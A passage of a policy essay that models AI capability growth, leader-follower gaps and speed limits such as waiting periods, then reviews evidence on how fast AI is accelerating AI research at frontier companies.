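When p is above 1, the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. For p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(k × time left until that date), so A doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed. If 16 months remain, the first doubling takes 8 months, the next 4, then 2, then 1, and A passes every finite level before the 16 months are up. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, because some limit would stop it first. But the curve could describe a long stretch of real progress before that limit, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish.

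### A follower a fixed time behind

Suppose a follower moves along the same curve as the leader, but a time L later, so that L is the leader's lead.

If p is below 1, the ratio of their capabilities shrinks towards 1. A falling stone is an example, because its speed is proportional to the square root of the distance it has fallen, which makes p = 1/2. If two stones are dropped from a very high cliff one second apart, then two seconds after the first drop, the first stone has fallen 20 metres and the second 5, a ratio of 4. After ten seconds they have fallen about 490 and 397 metres, a ratio of 1.2. The distance between them has grown from 15 metres to 93, but it is a much smaller proportion of the distance they have fallen, and they will still land one second apart.

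If p = 1, the leader's capability is A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and the follower's is A₀e^(k(t−L)). The ratio between them is e^(kL), which doesn't depend on the time t and so never changes. If capability doubles every three months, a leader three months ahead is always twice as capable as the follower, and one six months ahead is four times as capable.

The ratio depends on k, so it can be large even if it is constant. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. A follower three months behind would then be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. If capability used to double every ten months, the ratio would rise from about 1.2 to 8 and stay there.

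If p is above 1, the ratio grows without bound. For p = 2 it is 1 + L/(time left until the leader's blow-up date). With a lead of three months it develops like this:

| Time until the leader's blow-up date | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| about 1 week | 13 |

The follower is three months behind in every row. To hold the ratio at 1.25, it would have to cut that lag to about a week by the time the leader was one month from the blow-up date.

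It makes no difference how the lead arose. Because speed depends only on A, a developer that starts with less capability is at an earlier point on the same curve, as if it had started later. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this to whole economies, using the example of one economy eight times the size of another. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, that ratio stays the same. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the ratio grows, and the larger economy can end up producing more than 99% of the world's output.

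This simple version leaves out trade and copying. Forethought thinks copying is the best objection to it, since a follower can imitate what the leader had to discover, which reduces L in the equation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at ordinary human speed. If so, making the leader's progress 100 times faster would not make copying 100 times faster, and L would stay roughly fixed, as in the table. If AI also did the spying and reverse engineering, L might fall.

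Whether one system is "twice as capable" as another also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A constant ratio between two exponentially improving systems becomes a constant difference on a logarithmic scale. A lead measured in months is the same on every scale.

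A singularity also remains a singularity under most changes of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some popular measures can go to infinity after only a finite improvement. If an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizons behave rather like this, so an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

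### A developer at 90% of the speed

A speed limit can also slow a developer for as long as the limit applies, instead of setting it back once. Suppose two developers start at the same level, but one runs at 90% of the other's speed, so its k is a tenth smaller. The slower developer needs 1/0.9 times as long to reach any given level, whatever p is. It reaches the faster developer's month-24 level 2.7 months later.

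Under exponential growth, if the faster developer's capability doubles every three months, it doubles eight times in 24 months and reaches 256 times its starting level. The slower developer's capability doubles 7.2 times and reaches 147 times its starting level, so the ratio between the two multiples is about 1.7.

Now let p = 2, and set k so that the faster developer's blow-up date is month 24. After t months, the faster developer is at 1/(1 − t/24) times its starting level, and the slower one is at 1/(1 − 0.9t/24) times its own.

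| Month | Faster developer (p = 2) | Slower developer (p = 2) | Ratio (p = 2) | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 23 | 24 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 24 | unlimited | 10 | unlimited | 1.7 |

For the first 20 months, the slower developer is closer behind when p = 2 than it is under exponential growth. Someone comparing the two companies in month 18 would see nothing alarming. Nearly all of the gap opens in the last few months. When the faster developer's capability passes the top of the chart, the slower developer is only ten times as capable as it was at the start, but it reaches the same point 2.7 months later.

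The gap in time is the same in both cases, but the gap in capability is very different. Much of the argument about speed limits comes from confusing the two. People who call a 10% slowdown minor are usually counting months, while those who call it fatal are usually comparing capability at one moment. Who is right depends partly on what a leader could do in those 2.7 months.

Real capability has to level off somewhere. If both developers reach the same ceiling, the slower one gets there 2.7 months after the faster one, and the ratio of their capabilities returns to 1. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below the limits of intelligence, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a shortage of data on things people never write down.

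With a lasting slowdown, such as a waiting period after every model, the lag keeps growing, whereas with a single delay, such as Anthropic's postponed training run, it does not. A developer at 90% speed is 2.7 months behind after two years and 5.3 months behind after four. Even under exponential growth, the ratio then rises, doubling every 30 months in the example above, whereas after a single delay it would stay constant.

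A limit may also change more than k. A rule that keeps new models out of research weakens the feedback itself, and then even the gap in time can start small and end large. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives examples on an arbitrary scale, with one mark for human-level general AI and a higher one for superintelligence. Without any feedback from AI to AI research, AI in Burtsev's model reaches the lower mark after 24 years and the higher one after 96. Weak feedback brings the lower mark forward by only 2.7 years, but the higher one by 22. With strong feedback, AI reaches the lower mark after 4.5 years and the higher one less than half a year later. These years are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the real strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour.

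### An explosion needs ever shorter rounds

In the growth equation, every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, somebody has to find the improvement, build it into a model, test the model and put it to work before research speeds up. The generation time is the time this whole cycle takes.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker works the same way. Ord calculates that if they are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound must cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. Nobody notices steps that short, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. The steps in AI development can last months, and Ord's main result is that this changes what kind of explosion is possible.

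Suppose every round takes three months. Only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite and growth never becomes vertical, however large the gains are. If each round adds A² to A, the step-by-step version of p = 2, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth.

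For a singularity, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must fall towards zero, and fast enough that the rounds add up to a finite total. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over fitting infinitely many steps into a finite journey. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet it because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many of them can't be completed by any date.

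He illustrates it with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run on machines twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, the speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. Physical limits and the time it takes to build a chip factory would stop this long before then.

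The size of the gain in each round matters surprisingly little. Ord proves that growth has a singularity if the rounds get shorter fast enough and the sum of the gains has no upper limit. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding smaller and smaller amounts, if they don't shrink too quickly. If the rounds get shorter too slowly, even enormous gains don't produce a singularity.

This is why Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times. The more familiar doubling time does not distinguish shorter rounds from rounds with larger gains. If every round takes three months but each yields far more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero although no singularity can occur. Rising growth rates are not a sign of a singularity either. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on, it follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t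 in months, which is finite on every date.

Even without a singularity, growth can leave followers far behind if it is faster than exponential. On this curve, a developer three months behind the leader has about a quarter of the leader's capability at month 6 and about a twenty-third at month 12.

### What a minimum generation time does

A waiting period can set a minimum time for each generation. Without one, suppose the first round takes six months, each round triples capability, and each new generation of AI does the research twice as fast as the last. The rounds would take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and so on, ending at months 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25. By month 12, infinitely many rounds would be over and capability would have grown without limit.

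Under a rule that no round may take less than three months, the first two rounds stay the same because they are already long enough. The third takes three months instead of 1.5 and ends at month 12, with capability at 27 times its starting level. Capability then triples every three months.

Without the floor, a leader three months ahead of its follower is three times as capable at month 10, nine times at month 11 and 27 times at month 11.5, and the ratio grows without limit as month 12 approaches. If both obey the floor, the ratio stays at 3 from month 10 onward.

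The floor has turned p > 1 growth into p = 1 growth. Ord expects something like this even without a law, because it seems very unlikely that anyone can reduce the generation time to zero. He describes an explosion in which progress is exponential at a human pace at first, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and the generations get shorter. When they cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a machine's pace, until it nears a ceiling and levels off. A legal floor would end the acceleration earlier, leaving exponential progress at a slower pace.

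How much slower depends on the length of the floor. With a floor of 14 days, the length of Anthropic's voluntary wait, the example has no singularity either. But capability would eventually triple every two weeks, so a three-month lead would amount to six and a half rounds, making the leader more than 1,000 times as capable as the follower. In practice, the follower would be no better off than with no floor.

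Burtsev finds a similar limit in a different way. His model has a delay between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. He also defines a number R, which compares how much each improvement helps to produce the next with how much harder the next one is to find. If R is above 1, improvements amplify each other. Adding chips and researchers speeds this up, but only to a point, because the effect of an extra improvement can multiply by R at most once per delay. With R = 2 and a delay of three months, the effect can double at most once every three months, however much a company spends.

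The same idea of a delay gives a rough estimate of how much a waiting period slows a developer if no other developer observes one. Suppose growth is exponential, AI does all the research, and the AI doing it is always one waiting period behind the newest. The equation becomes dA/dt = k × (A one waiting period ago). If capability would otherwise double every three months, a 14-day wait leaves the developer with 91% of its former speed, almost exactly the speed of the slower developer in the earlier comparison. A 90-day wait leaves it with 64%. The same waits slow the developer more when AI improves faster. If capability would otherwise double every month, the figures fall to 78% and 42%.

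### When the floor holds

Above all, the limit has to cover small updates as well as new models. A company can improve its AI without training a new model by adjusting the existing model's weights, making it cheaper to run, or rewriting the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Twelve such updates of 10% each would more than triple capability, and under Amodei's wording perhaps none of them would trigger a wait. This exemption would be very damaging because, by Ord's theorem, small gains are enough for a singularity if the rounds keep getting shorter.

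Ord doubts that the quickest loops could take off on their own. He notes that an AI can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, while improving pretraining takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. An AI that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements. If he is right, exempting only scaffolds from a speed limit would do limited harm. Exempting every kind of small update at once would be riskier, because gains in one kind can make new gains possible in another.

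Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the time needed to train a model does not set a fixed limit on how fast AI can improve. A developer that makes training twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, so training runs can get shorter as software improves. By Forethought's very rough estimate, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, and the need to retrain raises this to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is greater if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation that began with a 100-day run, the intelligence explosion took about 16 months instead of 5. These figures leave out improvements that need no retraining, which Forethought thinks could allow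 a very fast takeoff. Unlike training time, a waiting period fixed by law would not shrink as software improves.

Forethought's estimate also shows how extreme the examples with p = 2 are. If software must double five times before the pace doubles, p is 1.2, whereas with p = 2 the pace doubles each time software does. For a developer whose capability currently doubles every three months, the blow-up date is a little over 4 months away if p = 2 and almost 22 months away if p = 1.2. The ratio between leader and follower grows without bound in both cases, but p = 1.2 leaves much more time for some other limit to take effect.

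A less obvious condition is that the gain per round must not grow. The 27-fold figure depends on each round tripling capability and no more, even when the AI has time to spare. The AI could finish the third round's work in 1.5 months, but the round has to last three. If it spends the remaining time finding further improvements at the same rate, the third round yields a ninefold gain, and capability at month 12 is 81 times the starting level instead of 27. The resulting AI could triple capability eight times in the next three months, which would bring it to more than 500,000 times the starting level by month 15. There is still no singularity, but the three-month floor has delayed growth very little.

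Several things could limit the gain per round. The easy discoveries may run out, some ideas may be impossible to test until the next model exists, and experiments need chips. Ord finds a constant percentage gain per round quite plausible, though nobody has shown that it would hold for fully automated research. In Lifland's model, research continues during a wait, which helps explain why the delays are so short. A cap on research compute would restrict the gain directly, which is a good reason to combine it with a waiting period, as Lifland and Dean would.

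The floor must also stay in place. If the government in the example repealed it at month 12, the AI could complete the next round in about three weeks and the one after that in less than two. Capability would diverge by month 13.5, so a year of regulation would have delayed the explosion by six weeks.

In the calculation where the ratio stays at 3, the follower obeys the floor too. If only the leader obeys it, a follower three months behind reaches its own blow-up date at month 15, when the leader has just completed its fourth round and is at 81 times its starting level.

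## Is AI research speeding itself up enough for this to matter?

If AI progress is exponential, a follower three months behind the leader keeps the same fraction of the leader's capability. If p is above 1, that fraction shrinks. Nobody has measured p for AI research as a whole. The available evidence comes from AI companies' reports on their own work, one outside assessment of Anthropic, and economic models fitted mostly to older data.

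### What the companies measure

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of how useful they are. In March, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic again expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

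Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a more useful figure: in March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

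Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI in "practically all parts of the company", including agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models. This describes how widely OpenAI's staff use AI, but not how much faster they work. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and had several models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their proposals with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models improved, but the researcher had gone wrong in every case, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than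 a researcher.

Staff surveys are the weakest of this evidence. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

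### From more code to faster progress

If these figures were right and AI let every researcher do four times as much of everything, software would improve only about 2.1 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula for software progress, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. The gain is smaller because the researchers would still be sharing the same chips for their experiments. If software normally contributes half of AI progress and growth in training compute the other half, AI as a whole would improve about 1.6 times as fast. An eightfold gain in labour would roughly double the overall pace.

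Estimates vary widely on how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess of about five times. The figure is around eight in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic estimated about forty, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. A survey answer of "four times" could therefore mean that progress has nearly doubled in speed or that it has barely changed.

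METR avoided this problem by measuring progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data on released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast the models' scores rose before and after October 2025, starting from March 2024. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

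*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI still mostly assists people. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

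The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real work.

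The 80% is even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also conflicts with a separate essay, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, in which Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the disagreement, because the number of chips a company uses for experiments can grow faster than the number it uses for final training runs.

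Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording obscured this. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

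*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers are working. If overall progress is twice as fast and training compute hasn't sped up, software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. They have also been using up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup may now be about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

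### A faster pace with or without a loop

A doubled pace could mean that AI raised the constant k in the growth equation and left p at 1, or that it started a loop in which each gain brings the next one sooner. A new method can also raise the pace once and leave it at the new level, and progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies took up reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning.

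Sceptics made a similar case about Mythos Preview, whose scores jumped in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than usual, in which case later models would fall back towards the trend. The company might also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. The writer Ramez Naam tried to check the size of the jump by having Claude convert Mythos Preview's score so that he could compare it with public ones.

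Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's finding has since weakened the argument from training compute. It is still reasonable to doubt comparisons between a company's internal scores and everyone else's, as the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 shows.

### Do returns outpace the difficulty of new ideas?

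The loop can sustain itself only if AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this with r, the returns to research, which is λ divided by β in the growth equation. If r is above 1, doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the software's efficiency. The software can then supply more than enough extra labour for the next doubling, so p is also above 1.

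In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought analysis, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. In image recognition, for example, the best programs in 2017 needed only an eighteenth of the computing power needed in 2012 to get the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers took longer than that to double, r was above 1. Looking across several fields, they concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. If so, fully automated research could produce dramatically better AI within months on the same chips.

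They put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli collects other estimates, which are lower on the whole:

| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

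Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend below it.

Chan and colleagues calculate the effect of values like these, assuming that AI does all the research and that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

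One of these inputs, the λ of 1.40, is odd because λ cannot exceed 1 in the standard model. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers much more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The correction is modest, but the need for it suggests that the historical data reflect something the model leaves out.

Computing power is a likely source of error in these estimates. It grew quickly over the same years, so researchers may be crediting good ideas with gains that came from more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than history suggests. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Economists have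 tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

### Can AI labour replace scarce chips?

Even if ideas stay easy enough to find, researchers still have to test them. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Those researchers would all need chips for their experiments. They might need fewer chips if they designed experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

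Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, extra labour adds less and less, eventually almost nothing. The self-improvement loop can then explode only if new ideas get easier to find as research advances, which few people expect.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Their first estimate was therefore 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily replace each other.

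But frontier models also grew, so testing an idea at a realistic scale took more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers, however many, achieves nothing without more experiments.

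Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no data on how much compute each company used for research. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

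The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms make the frontier model more efficient by the same factor, so an experiment at the frontier still takes the same share of the company's chips. Researchers could avoid this limit by using small models to predict what will work in large ones. They already do this for some questions, and AI may learn to do it better, but nobody knows the limits of this method.

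Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two estimates. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, only labour's share of the research effort then contributes to the feedback loop, so with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, r has to exceed about 1.8 rather than 1 for an explosion. Of the central estimates in the table, only the 1.89 for language models is above that threshold, and only slightly. A chip shortage could therefore prevent an explosion without stopping progress.

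In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list factors that might cause an acceleration to fade, including shortages of data, training compute and compute for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

A shortage of training data might keep AI from surpassing people in many fields, yet do little to slow the loop in AI research itself. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. People may also be unable to show a superhuman system how to do better. In mathematics and programming, models get around both limits by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. AI research is mostly like programming in this respect, since an agent can change some training code and soon see whether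 the result is better, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

Another weakness of the usual model is that it treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough mediocre ones equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

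In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion happens only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but progress is limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes over more of the work, but the same chips have to be spread across it.

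Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks behind them. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers at frontier companies about 2.4-fold, so returns for efficiency are only 1.07.

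Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from a period before AI did much research. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which might make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research taste than any human, which might make it more likely. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, which is a more reliable result. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than everything else combined.

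Because the central estimate is so close to the threshold, a speed limit that lowered the returns to efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion. But if the true value were at the top of Tadepalli's range, the limit would have to lower them by 60%, and at the bottom there would be no explosion even without a limit.

An "explosion" with returns of 1.07 would also be very slow. In Tadepalli's equations, cumulative research effort would have to double about 14 times before the growth rate doubled once. Values of r just above and just below 1 would look almost the same for years, even though many arguments treat r = 1 as the line between safety and catastrophe. For a company thinking of slowing down, how far r is above 1 matters much more than whether it is just above or just below.

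### Changing the pace or changing the loop

Burtsev approaches the same threshold differently, using a number R that compares how much one improvement helps to produce the next with how much harder the next one is to find. Burtsev divides the first quantity into the help that AI could give in principle and the fraction of it that gets through review, testing and training into the next model. If Claude proposes a hundred improvements and reviewers have time for only twenty, most of the potential gain never reaches the next model.

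This is one way to understand why AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the present process "lossy self-improvement". Lambert reserves the term RSI for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. If enough is lost in each round, AI can be very useful to its developers without setting off an explosion. But the losses may not last, because companies have strong reasons to reduce them. The rise from 1% to 26% in supervised but otherwise autonomous work suggests that Anthropic is doing so.

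In Burtsev's basic model, more chips, money or researchers speed up progress but don't change R. R changes when AI becomes more useful for research, when more of its work gets through to the next model, or when ideas become harder to find. So a company can progress very quickly with R below 1, or pass 1 while its progress still looks ordinary. R can also fall back below 1 once a line of research is nearly exhausted.

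The proposed limits also differ in whether they weaken the loop or slow its pace. A compute cap mainly slows the pace, though it may also weaken the loop if AI researchers can no longer test their ideas. A freeze on the models that do research weakens the loop. A waiting period lengthens each round without changing R.

Burtsev adds that companies can form a self-sustaining loop together even if none of them has one alone. Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.5 from their own work, and each gets another 0.3 from the published ideas and tools of each of the other two. Each company's own R is well below 1, but the combined R is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. An inspector who examined the companies one at a time would miss the loop.

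### What forecasters expect

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment as a sign that full RSI may be less than a year away if the trend continues, with no clear bottleneck. The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at a single company, so the forecast depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

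Ege Erdil expects a longer wait but does not dismiss an early intelligence explosion. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also helped produce the chess estimate of 0.83, the only central value below 1 in the table.

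Researchers were divided before the latest evidence appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have taken the subject more seriously than those who didn't.

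The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of p. The faster forecasts are plausible, since several estimates of r are above 1 and METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But estimates of r from before 2026 can't show whether today's loop sustains itself, and one year of faster progress is too short to show the shape of the curve.

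### What would settle it

The simplest test is to repeat METR's measurement. If Anthropic's progress a year from now is still about twice the old rate, AI has raised k and growth is still close to exponential. If it is three or four times the old rate, and compute and staff have grown no faster than before, p is probably above 1. A smaller change would be weak evidence, because the interval on the current estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

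By Cotra's reasoning, researchers have to keep getting faster just to maintain a faster pace of progress, because they use up easy ideas sooner. If they went from ten to twenty times their old speed and the pace of progress stayed the same, either ideas would be getting harder to find or a shortage of chips would be holding researchers back. Extra compute for experiments would help distinguish the two. If progress jumped soon after a company added it, chips were the bottleneck.

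Companies already have much of the data that could narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues want them to report how much of their research budget they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers, which would help economists estimate r. Tadepalli wants figures on how quickly frontier models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Burtsev would track improvements over several generations to see whether each helps the next more than the last one did, because a rising benchmark score can't show this.

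Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them would be the least reliable of the monthly figures that California's SB 27 would require. The compute figures would be more valuable, especially if companies had to report the chips that run experiments separately from the chips that run AI researchers.

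## How large are today's leads, and how fast do followers catch up?

A company that accepts a speed limit its rivals don't share loses part of its lead over them. How much it can lose without falling behind depends on the rival. The top American companies are only weeks apart. The best model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best closed one in general ability, and six or seven months behind in hacking. Estimates of China's lag behind the United States range from about two months to a year.

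### The top American companies

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it was released on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. In October, Astra had shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so Google was less than two months behind Anthropic.

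With scores this close, an apparent lead of a few weeks may not be real. Bogaart and colleagues give OpenAI's Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that OpenAI was actually behind. A company that delayed by a month could easily lose first place.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can only send it requests.

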